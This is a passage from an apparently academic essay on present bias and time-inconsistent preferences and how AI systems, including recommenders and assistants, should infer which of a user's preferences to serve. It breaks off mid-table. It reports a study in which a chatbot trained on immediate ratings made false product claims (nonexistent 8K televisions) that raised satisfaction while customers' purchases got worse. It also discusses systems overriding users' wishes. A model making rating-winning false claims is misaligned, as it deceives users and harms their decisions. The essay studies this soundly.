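O'Donoghue and Rabin would reply that nearly all the inconsistency concerns the immediate present, so β and δ describe people better than the hyperbola does. They concede that little direct evidence compares the two. They also point out that if someone discounts steadily and cares 1% more about today than tomorrow, her weight on a day one year away is 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 0.026. Nobody, they say, cares forty times more about now than about next year, so they count any noticeable impatience from one day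 to the next as present bias. A program that estimates δ from daily choices would treat as a value most of the impatience they want to remove. It would need to estimate δ from choices between distant dates instead.

### Why should the plan outrank the act?

The long-run criterion assumes that Carol judges better in advance. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, question this assumption. One observer might trust her earlier choice because she makes it before temptation can affect her. Another might trust her later choice because people think about a reward too abstractly in advance and appreciate it properly only when it is in front of them. Her choices alone can't show which observer is right.

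Bernheim and Rangel therefore propose treating the time of choosing as a circumstance, like the order of items on a menu. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They prove that every other standard that never overrules a person's choices makes fewer comparisons than this one. Carol sometimes chooses the workout and sometimes chooses to skip it, so neither ranks above the other. If the workout's benefit were above 24, she would choose it both in advance and on the day, and wouldn't need any help. A system that followed this rule strictly could never improve on anything she freely chose.

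The rule is silent about a great deal. For someone with present bias, Bernheim and Rangel show that plan A counts as better than plan B only if

Σ (βδ)^t u(a_t) > u(b₀) + β Σ δ^t u(b_t)

where u(a_t) and u(b_t) are her welfare at time t under each plan, scaled so that consuming nothing counts as zero. The sum on the left starts at t = 0, and the sum on the right at t = 1. Plan B gets her ordinary weights, but plan A loses a factor of β for every period of delay, not just once.

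Suppose β is 0.95 per day and δ is 1. Plan A brings 100 units in thirty days and plan B brings 50 tomorrow. The left side is 100 × 0.95³⁰, about 21, and the right side is 47.5, so the rule can't rank them. She would take plan A if she had to choose directly between the two, whether today or tomorrow. The rule can't rank the plans because it covers every possible sequence of decisions, and in some sequence of daily temptations she would end up with plan B. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that with a β like this the rule may help with short-term procrastination but not with retirement.

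They suggest two ways to make it more informative. One is to set aside choices in which the person misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. These visitors know that the traffic comes from the right, and nobody would infer that they want to be run over. The naive gym-goer, who buys a membership she will never use, also misunderstands her options, because she wrongly predicts her own behaviour. Once her choice to buy the membership is set aside, going straight home ranks above paying the fee and then going home. So a system could warn her about the wasted fee and still have no grounds for pushing her to exercise.

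This approach may offer a stronger case for correction in smokers. In earlier work, Bernheim and Rangel cited evidence that repeated use of an addictive substance disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when familiar cues are present. They concluded that welfare judgments should rest on choices made away from those cues, such as commitments. On this view, a smoker's plan takes priority over the act of smoking because it was made away from the cues, rather than because it is a plan.

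The other way is to keep only choices in which a person settles her whole future at once, and to drop those she makes step by step. The best plan is then the one she would choose at the first moment. Their explanation is that nobody can choose her own past, so an observer doesn't know what she will later wish she had done. With any other plan, there is some change she would prefer at the first moment, and for all the observer knows, she would prefer it at every later moment too. Only the plan she wants most at the first moment rules this out, because she would like any change to it less at that moment, whatever her later views about the past turn out to be.

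When the first period is short, this comes close to the long-run criterion. But the result depends on which moment counts as the start. Carol's first view favours going if the assistant meets her a week before the workout, but skipping if it meets her at the gym door. Bernheim and Rangel present this as a defence of the long-run criterion only in certain settings, which do not include the gym door.

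### The inner rational agent

Some economists avoid choosing between Carol's two views by saying that one of them isn't really hers. On this account, she has stable underlying preferences, but limited attention, information or self-control distorts how she acts on them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this picture divides a human being into a perfectly rational agent and a faulty psychological shell around it. Psychologists have found no such agent, and consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do.

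They accept that people make mistakes. For example, a customer who picks a more expensive energy tariff for the same product and quantity has made a mistake, because the tariffs can be ranked by price, whatever she thinks. But an apple and a Mars bar can't be ranked independently of what the person choosing thinks.

Their main example is SuperReasoner, who is exactly like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence and information and perfect self-control. In a cafeteria, Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit the staff display more prominently. SuperReasoner knows everything about what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. But suppose this knowledge doesn't settle which is better overall. He still feels drawn to the more prominent one, and he breaks no rule of reasoning if he takes it. So removing Joe's reasoning errors might not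 reveal a hidden preference between cake and fruit.

The same doubt applies to Carol. Self-control here means carrying out her earlier plan to exercise, so judging her choice by what she would do with perfect self-control assumes that the plan was right. Someone who thought her later view was better could equally say that with perfect spontaneity she would stay at home.

A defender of correction can answer that it doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it, and regrets each binge as soon as it ends. These are ordinary attitudes held by one person, and they fit together better without the binges. The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied along these lines to Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, who had criticised his account of preference. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), they acknowledged that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they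 were criticising.

This seems the right answer for people whose attitudes mostly agree. It helps less when they don't, because requiring consistency doesn't settle what should change. The woman could become consistent by giving up either the binges or the regret. Infante and colleagues concede that a model with a far-sighted and a short-sighted part may reasonably represent a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails, but they are more doubtful about extending it to everyday choices.

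### Is consistency a requirement at all?

Changing your mind is not in itself irrational. Rizzo and Whitman argue that people can pursue their purposes sensibly without the tidy preferences that economic models assume. The philosopher Craig Callender goes further in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, where he makes the best case he can for exponential discounting as a standard of rationality and concludes that it fails.

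The usual argument for consistency is that inconsistent people can be exploited. A trader could sell Carol the commitment for nearly 4 and then, on the day, sell her the release for nearly 2. She would skip the workout, as she would have done anyway, and lose almost 6 units. In *Rationality and Future Discounting* (2020), Arif Ahmed objects that the standard version of Parfit's defence of discounting supports only a form of discounting that would expose a person to such losses.

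But the trade works only if Carol doesn't expect the second offer, since she wouldn't pay for a commitment if she knew she would buy her way out of it. An exploitable person may therefore need better foresight more than different preferences.

The best reply to the sceptics relies on Carol's own standard and doesn't treat consistency as valuable in itself. Never going to the gym is bad for her by the standard she holds every day, including the days she stays at home. A system can treat this habit as a mistake without requiring her to discount exponentially or never change her mind. This reply doesn't show that skipping a single workout is a mistake, and it may not be one.

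### Letting people say what counts as a bias

If behaviour can't show which of a person's preferences should guide a system, the system could ask her. In an interview in Davey's *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment* (2018), Owain Evans, first author of the donut-shop paper, described someone who has promised to clean the house and then can't resist a last-minute party. Evans didn't see how inverse reinforcement learning alone could determine whether this is a bias or she values living for the moment.

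Armstrong, who with Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate values from biases, proposed an answer in *Learning (meta-)preferences*. His model starts with the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals, then corrects them for bias. The correction depends entirely on her own higher-order preferences, so nothing counts as a bias unless she regards it as one at some level. For example, she might not want worry or prejudice to influence her decisions, or she might want her plans to be consistent over time. If the party-goer is happy to be someone who drops the housework for a friend, the system has nothing to correct.

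Higher-order preferences can conflict too. A person may want to stop procrastinating, but not if it would make her less imaginative. Armstrong gives priority to the higher-level preference and considers only three levels above ordinary preferences, a rather arbitrary limit.

A smoker who wants to quit thinks her craving shouldn't decide the matter, so the system should help her quit. The method suits this case best, although a stated wish to quit can be weak. In the American survey, at least 14% of smokers said they wanted to quit but hadn't tried within the past year. Some may have given the answer they thought was respectable.

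Bernheim and Rangel raise a deeper objection to letting a smoker choose which of her choices should count tonight. She has to make that choice before tonight, at the same distance from the craving as her plan to quit, so it can't independently settle the conflict between the two. A further choice about that choice has the same problem, and the series has no natural end. But an assistant, unlike an economist who relies only on choices, can ask her while she is smoking. If she says then that she wishes she didn't want the cigarette, her judgment no longer depends on distance from the craving.

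**A smoker who doesn't want to quit** may simply enjoy smoking. O'Donoghue and Rabin, who did much to bring present bias into economics, think differences in how much people smoke are far more likely to come from tastes, prices and peer pressure in their youth than from differences in present bias. If smoking is still worth it to her with β set to 1, neither the long-run criterion nor Armstrong's method gives a reason to correct her choice, and only temporal neutrality might.

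The two methods disagree about a smoker who would turn down next month's cigarettes today, knows she will smoke them anyway, and doesn't mind. The long-run criterion treats the reversal as an error, while Armstrong's method accepts her view of it. Her view seems the better guide if she understands the risks. Addiction makes this less certain. Armstrong notes that addicts may prefer to continue even though, before they started, they would have preferred never to become addicted. He also suggests learning from a period the system couldn't influence, such as the past year, but if she has smoked for twenty years, that record contains only opinions she formed as a smoker.

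Suppose a smoker wants to quit on 28 mornings out of 30 but on only 6 evenings. If the system asks her twice each morning and once each evening whether she wants to quit, 69% of her answers are yes. If it asks once each morning and twice each evening, 44% are. The choice of schedule therefore determines whether most of her answers favour quitting.

Real preferences shift in this way. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose free snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick unhealthy snacks, whatever the hour of delivery. They seem to have judged next week's hunger by their current hunger. This isn't present bias, because every snack was a week away, so setting β to 1 would not correct it.

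Armstrong recognized that an AI system could shape a person's higher-order preferences through its choice of questions. One safeguard is to apply Bernheim and Rangel's test to the answers, so that the system acts on a higher-order preference only if the smoker expresses it in both the morning and the evening. Her wish to quit fails this test. But she might say at both times that her morning judgment should decide, as people do when they ask a friend to hide their cigarettes and ignore what they say later. If she says so only in the morning, she has not authorized the system to favor that judgment. It can still show her that her answers depend on the time of day, which she may not know.

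### Advising, offering a commitment and overriding

Human advisers already have duties that bear on this question. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or the manager of a trust, must act with loyalty and care towards the person they serve. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* describes two legal models of loyalty, an obedience model in which the adviser follows instructions and a best-interests model in which the adviser has more discretion. The obedience model gives no clear guidance when the client is time-inconsistent. If she tells an assistant on Sunday never to order cigarettes and on Monday to order some, the assistant has to disobey one of those instructions.

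*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* favours serving the user's best interests, because no set of instructions can cover everything a complex system does. Its example is an email provider that keeps deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by accident. It also cites Puaschunder's argument that an adviser with such a duty may be obliged to correct a client's inconsistency, or even to be more patient than the client is. In practice, the system would learn the client's rewards at one level of patience, then make recommendations using the same rewards with greater patience.

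That procedure has two weaknesses. First, greater patience can mean removing β or raising δ, and only removing β appeals to a disagreement within the client. Second, Skalse and Abate's theorems give a reason to avoid this step, since Carol's skipped workouts fit two sets of rewards that lead to opposite advice once her present bias is removed. The simplest way for the adviser to choose between the two sets is to ask her how unpleasant she finds the workout.

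The fiduciary argument is much stronger for advice than for control. An adviser can tell a naive client that she has planned forty times to start tomorrow and has never started. This corrects a false belief about her own behavior, and nearly everyone in this debate would allow it. Even Bernheim and Rangel's strict approach sets aside choices that rest on wrong forecasts. But advice doesn't always help. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in 1999 that people who foresee their own weakness sometimes give in sooner than people who don't.

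A system can also offer a commitment and leave the decision to the user. In *Optimal taxes for sin goods*, O'Donoghue and Rabin compare simple taxes on unhealthy goods with "sin licenses", which induce people to choose in advance how much they will consume. A tax raises the price for every buyer, whereas a license lets someone who is content to smoke plan on a large amount and someone who wants to cut down plan on less. They find licenses better in some cases.

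Overriding means acting against what the person wants at the time. The self-driving car that carried its passenger past the donut shop did this, although she could have taken the wheel. Whether it beats offering a commitment depends on who the users are. Suppose a fraction p of them are like Carol, who gains 8 by the long-run criterion if she exercises, and the rest are like David, who loses 2. A system that makes everyone exercise produces an average gain of

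8p − 2(1 − p) = 10p − 2

which is positive if more than a fifth of users are like Carol. An advance commitment does David no harm, because he declines it, but it helps only the Carols who foresee that they will need it. If half of them do, the average gain is 4p. Overriding then comes out ahead only if more than a third of users are like Carol. If all of them foresee it, offering the commitment is always at least as good.

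Some of these assumptions favour the commitment. In the gym experiment by Carrera and colleagues, many people accepted contracts they had no obvious use for, so some Davids would sign up by mistake and end up worse off. But the calculation also ignores David's objection to being made to exercise, and it treats the 8 units as settled, although they come from the criterion in dispute. Advice could also change the numbers, since a naive Carol who sees her own record may come to want the commitment.

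## What happens when AI systems learn from impatient choices?

Systems that learn from millions of people mostly learn from what people do, or from how they rate something at the time, and rarely ask them which of their preferences should count. Recommender systems, for example, pick the posts, videos or articles to show each person, and usually learn from engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent watching. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that in April 2023 Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten types of engagement, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

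### Longer visits, lower welfare

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, ask what would happen if a platform tried only to make its users happy but could learn only from their behaviour. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or she may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away. If she had finished a bowl of salad, the host could more safely assume that she wanted more.

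Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 2 looks ahead and decides whether she opens the app. After each item, system 2 still wants more with probability q. Until it has had enough, each item is worth v to her on average, compared with 1 for whatever else she could be doing. After that, items are worth nothing to her. System 1 reacts only to the item in front of her. Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, and when one does, she moves on to the next without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

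On average, she sees 1/(1 − q) items that she wants and gains v − 1 from each. She then sees another p/(1 − p) items that she doesn't want and loses 1 on each:

average visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

average welfare = (v − 1)/(1 − q) − p/(1 − p)

If the second figure would be negative, system 2 foresees this and she never opens the app. In the table, v is 2 and q is 0.9, so she always wants 10 items on average, and only the moreishness changes.

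| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Her welfare per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

The platform has data for the middle column but not for the last. If it treats longer visits as a sign of satisfaction, it will keep making the content more moreish until visits average almost 20 items and she gains almost nothing from them. If it then makes the content one step more moreish, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that maximises the length of visits always leaves the user with zero welfare.

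Longer visits can also be good for her. If p stays at 0 and q rises from 0.9 to 0.95 because the content holds her considered interest for longer, visits again average 20 items, but her welfare doubles to 20. A platform that tracks only average visit length can't distinguish this case from the one in which she gains nothing, just as an observer can't tell Carol and David apart when they skip the gym equally often.

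A change often makes content both better and more moreish. Suppose v rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + p. Her welfare then peaks at 14.7, when p is about 0.68 and a visit lasts about 12 items. Visits are longest, at nearly 30 items, when p is about 0.95, but by then her welfare has fallen back to zero. So as p rises, engagement can go from being a good guide to welfare to being a bad one, and the length of visits doesn't show where this happens.

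Kleinberg and colleagues mention present bias as one of several reasons why people might act against their own preferences, and their model isn't specifically about it. System 1 is also more extreme than Carol, since it gives no weight to what she could be doing instead. In the model, system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones, which assumes an answer to which view should count.

It also assumes that she foresees her own behaviour, which is why she quits when visits stop being worthwhile. A naive user would expect to leave after 10 items, so she would keep coming back. With p at 0.95 and v at 2, she would see 29 items and lose 9 units per visit, and the platform would get no warning of the loss.

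If a user has some foresight, her decision to open the app is better evidence of her considered preferences than anything she does afterwards, because she makes it before system 1 has anything to react to. Milli and colleagues describe a recommender by Agarwal and colleagues that uses this idea. It estimates whether its recommendations matched people's reflective preferences by modelling when they return. But people also open apps out of habit, so a return visit is weaker evidence than a commitment to exercise.

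### Ranking by what people say they want

Researchers can also look beyond clicks by asking people what they want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users and had them install a browser extension. It collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person and, for comparison, the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants answered questions about the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter.

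The tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger than those in the chronological selection (by 0.47 standard deviations), were more partisan (by 0.24) and showed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (also by 0.24). After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

By their own account, people slightly preferred the algorithm's selection of tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was not a bad guide overall. But for political tweets, they preferred the chronological selection, by 0.18 standard deviations. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform with the algorithm. The ranking that keeps them there longer therefore also shows them political tweets that they say they want less than the chronological ones.

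Milli and colleagues then simulated a timeline based on stated preferences by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted from her twenty or so. This timeline was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But the improvement came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Even on reflection, people seem to prefer hearing from those who agree with them, and a system that follows their considered preferences could strengthen that tendency.

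When users can answer only "yes", "indifferent" or "no", many tweets tie, and Milli and colleagues found that breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced hostility without showing people more from their own side. That rule comes from the designer's view of what is good for users or society, not from users' answers. The simulation also had few tweets to choose from, about half of which the algorithm had already selected for engagement. A platform with a larger pool might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome.

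Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, asked about the conflict more directly by having 898 people rate news articles twice, once for how much they actually wanted to read each one and once for how much they would ideally want to. They trained one recommender on each set of ratings. The one trained on ideal preferences was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, and the one trained on actual preferences was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

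In the main experiment, each of 6,488 new participants got a single article, which was either recommended based on her actual preferences, recommended based on her ideal preferences, or picked at random. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two recommendation methods would have selected different articles. They could choose the recommended article or a random draw from a set of ten. When the recommendation was based on actual preferences, 52% chose it, compared with 40% when it was based on ideal preferences. Most people in the ideal-preference group therefore chose the random draw.

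Everyone then read the recommended article, whatever they had chosen. On seven-point scales, people who read an actual-preference article enjoyed it more (4.02 versus 3.52). People who read an ideal-preference article felt better off for having read it (3.91 versus 3.20) and felt their time was better spent (4.26 versus 3.87). They were also willing to pay about a fifth more per month for the service.

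Which group did better depends on the standard, and a supporter of the later self could point to the extra enjoyment. Participants also judged for themselves, in a single sitting, whether they were better off. Someone who thinks she ought to read about personal finance may also think she ought to feel better off afterwards, and the experiment didn't follow people to see whether they managed their money any differently. But the result is evidence against the idea that people simply resent being steered towards their ideals, because they rated the company that did so as having their interests more at heart and were slightly more inclined to use it again.

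Neither experiment measures β. People said what they wanted while looking at the tweets or articles, so these studies compare behaviour with reflection. A test of present bias would compare an earlier choice with a later one. A reader might click on a scandal because she overweights the pleasure of the next five minutes, or because the headline catches her attention before she has thought about it. The same recommender could help in both cases, but a system could learn about how she discounts only from the first.

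Stated preferences can't simply replace behaviour, either. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) points out that people often know what they prefer without knowing why, and recommends adding self-reports to behavioural data. Platforms also have far fewer survey answers than clicks, so a recommender that relied on stated preferences alone would have little data on most users.

### Ratings that come before the consequences

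Developers of AI assistants do collect judgments, but usually immediate ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this can go wrong when the value of an answer depends on what happens later. A customer who rates shopping advice at the end of the conversation has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and her prediction depends on what the chatbot has just told her. Training on her rating therefore favours answers that raise her expectations, whether or not the answers are true.

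Their alternative is to have the evaluator see a simulated outcome before rating the chatbot's advice. After the chatbot answers, the customer decides what to buy, and a second model simulates the result, such as whether the television has the 8K resolution she asked for. The simulation doesn't draw on the chatbot's claims, so a false claim can't make the outcome look better. According to Liang and colleagues, this holds even if the simulation is sometimes inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said.

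The researchers trained small open models (Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B) to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses. A larger language model stood in for the human evaluator and supplied 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In the shopping task, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings earned steadily higher satisfaction while its customers' purchases got worse. In one example, it claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none on offer did. The chatbot trained with simulated hindsight correctly said that none had 8K resolution.

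Liang and colleagues then tested both chatbots on 200 people, who each shopped for an item that had to meet a specific requirement. Participants rated the chatbot right after deciding, and again after learning whether the item met the requirement. The third column of the table gives the objective value of the choice, which is −1 for an item that fails the requirement, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

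| Training | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Value of the choice | Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | −0.16 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Simulated hindsight | 3.69 | 0.43 | 3.71 | 23% |

A company that compared the two on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference, and might have picked the one that left its customers worse off than if they had bought nothing.

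This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters, but it isn't evidence of impatience. A perfectly patient customer would also have given the first chatbot a good rating, because she believed what it told her. The correction is easy to accept because her rating was based on a false belief, and she never wanted a television that lacked what she asked for.

Impatience would be harder to deal with. Suppose Carol asks a chatbot whether to work out today, and it tells her, truthfully, that she deserves a rest. She would be pleased at that moment, so a rating collected then would be biased toward resting. A rating collected after the workout would avoid that bias, but it could mislead in the same way as regret over a dessert. By then the effort is over and only the benefit is left, so even David might approve of advice to exercise, although the effort outweighed the benefit for him.

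Liang and colleagues formally define a person's utility as covering everything from the end of the conversation onwards, so David's effort would count in full. People giving ratings may not follow that definition. The definition also discounts exponentially, so it does not include β.

The method will also be harder to apply when the consequences take years to appear. A program can look up whether a television has 8K resolution, but rating advice about smoking in hindsight would require a believable simulation of the next thirty years. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for decisions with several stages.

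### Time preferences measured in language models

When a language model replaces the human evaluator, as in that training, how it weighs earlier outcomes against later ones can affect what the trained system learns. Researchers have tried to measure how language models make this tradeoff by giving them the same choices economists give people.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports an experiment in which models chose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. A hyperbolic curve fit the choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, much more closely than an exponential curve did. In larger models, the hyperbolic fit was better and the exponential fit was worse.

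*Utility Engineering* takes this to mean that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the curve's shape doesn't show that, because the weight also depends on the discount parameter k. A hyperbolic chooser with a k of 1 per month gives a payment five years away a weight of about 0.016, while one with a k of 0.01 per month gives it about 0.63. The experiment also doesn't show that the models reverse their preferences, because one option was always immediate. A model that discounts for an unknown risk, and would stick to its plans, could have given the same answers.

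Measured patience also varies widely between tests. *LLM economicus?* (2024) found that all the models it covered discounted more steeply than people do, over delays of a month to 50 years. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite with a standard questionnaire of 27 choices. Its models had a discount rate, k, below 0.005 per day, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a payment 30 days away has a weight of at least 0.87 for the models and about 0.72 for people. Models may have become more patient between the two studies, but the tests also used different sums and delays, so they don't establish a trend.

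*Artificial Finance* (2025) compares estimates of β and δ for seven models with those for people in 53 countries, and places the models towards the patient end on both. Four of the models had a δ above 1, which implies a preference for later money over earlier money. The median β for Google's Gemini was 1.13. *Artificial Finance* treats both results as signs of incoherent reasoning. A β above 1 isn't so strange on its own, since Cerrone found about as many people biased towards later money as towards earlier money. Such a bias would be odd as a settled preference, but ordinary noise can also produce a β estimate above 1.

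A model's answers may not follow any discount function at all. However patient someone is, she should choose the later payment more often when it is larger and less often when the delay is longer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it covers didn't show this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. Fitting a curve to such answers will still produce a value of k, but that value doesn't describe a preference.

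Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested coherence differently, by offering models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. They sometimes added that the money had to be useful within a deadline of one to five years, in which case only the first option makes sense. Qwen3-4B, the small open model they studied most closely, picked the ten-year option about half the time. Its choice depended on the order of the options and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and the Claude models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

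Asking a model to reason step by step also changed its measured patience. Qwen's 4-billion-parameter model became more present-biased, while the 8-billion-parameter version became more patient. A developer using one of these models as a judge could therefore unintentionally change how much weight the model gives the future by changing the instructions.

It may be possible to set a model's time preference deliberately. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found the parts of Qwen3-4B that most affected its choices between short-term and long-term options. They added a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity there, which multiplied the odds of the long-term option over the short-term one by about 3.4. Stronger interventions made the model's answers worse. They call this evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model. Even if the method works on larger models, someone still has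 to decide how patient a model should be.

### From answers to actions

All these tests ask a model what it would choose, but it receives nothing whichever option it picks. It has no needs to spend money on, so its answers can't reflect a wish to consume sooner, though they may reflect what it has learned about people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) includes a conversation in which a user asked a chatbot to explain its answers to a discounting test. The chatbot replied that it had no preferences of its own and had estimated a switching point from research on human impatience, including David Laibson's.

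If that explanation is right, the test measured the chatbot's model of an average person. But the chatbot's explanation is not good evidence either. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that language models' answers about themselves predict their behaviour no better than their answers about AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did.

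Economic tests have a similar problem. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed to care more about others and the environment when they answered questions about their priorities than when they played strategic games, where they favoured their own payoffs more strongly than their answers predicted. The paper doesn't deal with time preference, but it gives a reason not to assume that a discount curve from a questionnaire will predict how a model acts over a long task. *Strangers to Themselves* also lists studies in which stated preferences did predict behaviour in particular settings, so the link has to be checked case by case.

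One check is to make a model carry out its choice. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between tasks and then perform the ones they chose. The models tended to pick shorter tasks for tedious work, such as alphabetising, than for creative work. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be helpful but unwelcome. These preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. A preference for shorter tedious tasks isn't a time preference, but a similar experiment could let a model choose between a little tedious work now and more later in the same session, and then hold it to that schedule.

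Questionnaire results are still useful when the model will be used to answer such questions. An assistant that recommends $1,000 now over $1,500 next year, whatever the cause, will give that advice to everyone who asks. A system meant to learn a particular person's values risks filling gaps in her data with an average person's patience, or with whatever level of patience the wording of the question happens to produce.

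### When a less accurate model gives better help

A system that encourages healthy behaviour has a narrower task than learning its user's values, because it only needs to predict when she won't follow through without help. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such a system should model its user as a hyperbolic discounter. The paper's example is an app that reminds people to do physical therapy. A reminder makes the user temporarily less short-sighted, but too many reminders annoy her.

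They suggest giving the app an exponential model with a discount factor of 1/(1 + k), where k is the user's hyperbolic constant. This model matches her real discounting one step ahead but discounts too steeply at every later delay. Suppose k is 1, so the factor is 0.5. Completing the therapy is worth 1 to her and is four steps away, while watching television is one step away. The table shows the results for two values of television and includes a model with a factor of 0.8 for comparison.

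| Value of television | Her real valuation (television, therapy) | App's estimate with a factor of 0.5 | App's estimate with a factor of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15, 0.20: does the therapy | 0.15, 0.06: sends a reminder | 0.24, 0.41: sends none |
| 0.5 | 0.25, 0.20: watches television | 0.25, 0.06: sends a reminder | 0.40, 0.41: sends none |

With a factor of 0.5, the app sends the reminder she needs and one she doesn't. With 0.8, it sends no reminder either time, and the second time she watches television. Moore and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an app using a factor of 1/(1 + k) never misses a necessary reminder if it also assumes reminders are fully effective. It sends fewer unnecessary reminders than it would with e^(−k), another common approximation, which discounts even more steeply.

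Moore and colleagues then simulated people in 1,000 small random problems in which the app had to learn from experience where each action led. The exponential app did better than the hyperbolic one, even though the simulated people were hyperbolic and the hyperbolic app was given their true k. When both apps had learned only part of the map of where actions led, the hyperbolic app made small errors that caused it to miss more necessary reminders. Once it had the true map, it performed as well as an app that had full information about the person.

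This result depends on how the apps were scored. An app earned 1 point if the person reached her goal, lost 1 if she settled for the distraction, and lost 0.1 for each reminder. A missed reminder could therefore lower the score about twenty times as much as an unnecessary one, which favours a model that exaggerates people's short-sightedness. But reminding people at every step did badly, so the exponential model's advantage didn't come only from sending more reminders.

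The finding doesn't show that people discount exponentially. The hyperbolic app estimated more accurately how much each option was worth to the person, and did worse only at deciding when to step in. The finding also doesn't show which outcome people value. Moore and colleagues fixed the therapy as the goal and gave it the highest reward, so neither app had to infer whether the person would rather watch television. They also left preference reversals out of the simulation, so it couldn't test whether either app would help someone who plans to exercise and then changes her mind, or whether offering her a commitment would work better than a reminder.

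Moore and colleagues suggest investigating whether a well-chosen exponential model might also be good enough for inverse reinforcement learning. The approximation could do more harm there. With k at 1, the person's real discounting gives an outcome ten steps away a weight of 1/11, or about 0.09, while the exponential model gives it a weight of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. If she made some effort to reach that outcome, a program using the exponential model would have to infer that she valued it about 93 times as much as she does.

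## Is neglect of descendants a value, an error or a gap in the data?

A reminder app mainly affects its user, but a system that advises on savings, energy or public spending also affects people who aren't born yet. To serve its user's values, such a system needs an estimate of w, the weight she gives to those people's welfare. Her impatience in her own life is a poor guide to w. Carol's skipped workouts affect nobody born later, so her gym record would look the same whether w was 0, 0.1 or 1. A program could learn her β and δ exactly from that record and still have no evidence about w.

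Savings are only slightly more informative. Someone who dies with a large estate may have wanted her grandchildren to have it, or she may have been saving for a longer old age than she got. Frederick (2006), in *Valuing future life and future lives*, distinguishes discounting one's own future welfare from discounting the welfare of other people who will be alive later. He distinguishes both from giving an outcome less weight because it will do less good, as when money goes to someone who is already rich.

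Studies conflict on whether people who are impatient for themselves also neglect later people. Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1994), in *Preferences for Life Saving Programs*, found that Americans who always chose $10,000 now over a larger sum years later also gave less weight to saving lives in the future. Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) found that people who showed equal concern for all generations were also more concerned about their own future. But Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, cites a survey by Jacobs and Matthews in which people who were more impatient for themselves were less impatient about public policy, and another by Bechtel and colleagues that found no relationship. Because even the direction of the link is in doubt, a program shouldn't use δ as a proxy for w.

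### Asking about lives now and later

The alternative is to ask people directly. Cropper and colleagues telephoned more than 3,000 American households in 1990 and 1991. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people in 25 years, and the government could afford a programme to save only one of the two groups. Both programmes cost the same. The researchers varied the numbers, and gave different samples different delays, to estimate how many later lives the median respondent treated as equal to one life today.

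| Delay in years | Later lives equal to one life today | Implied discount rate per year |
|---|---|---|
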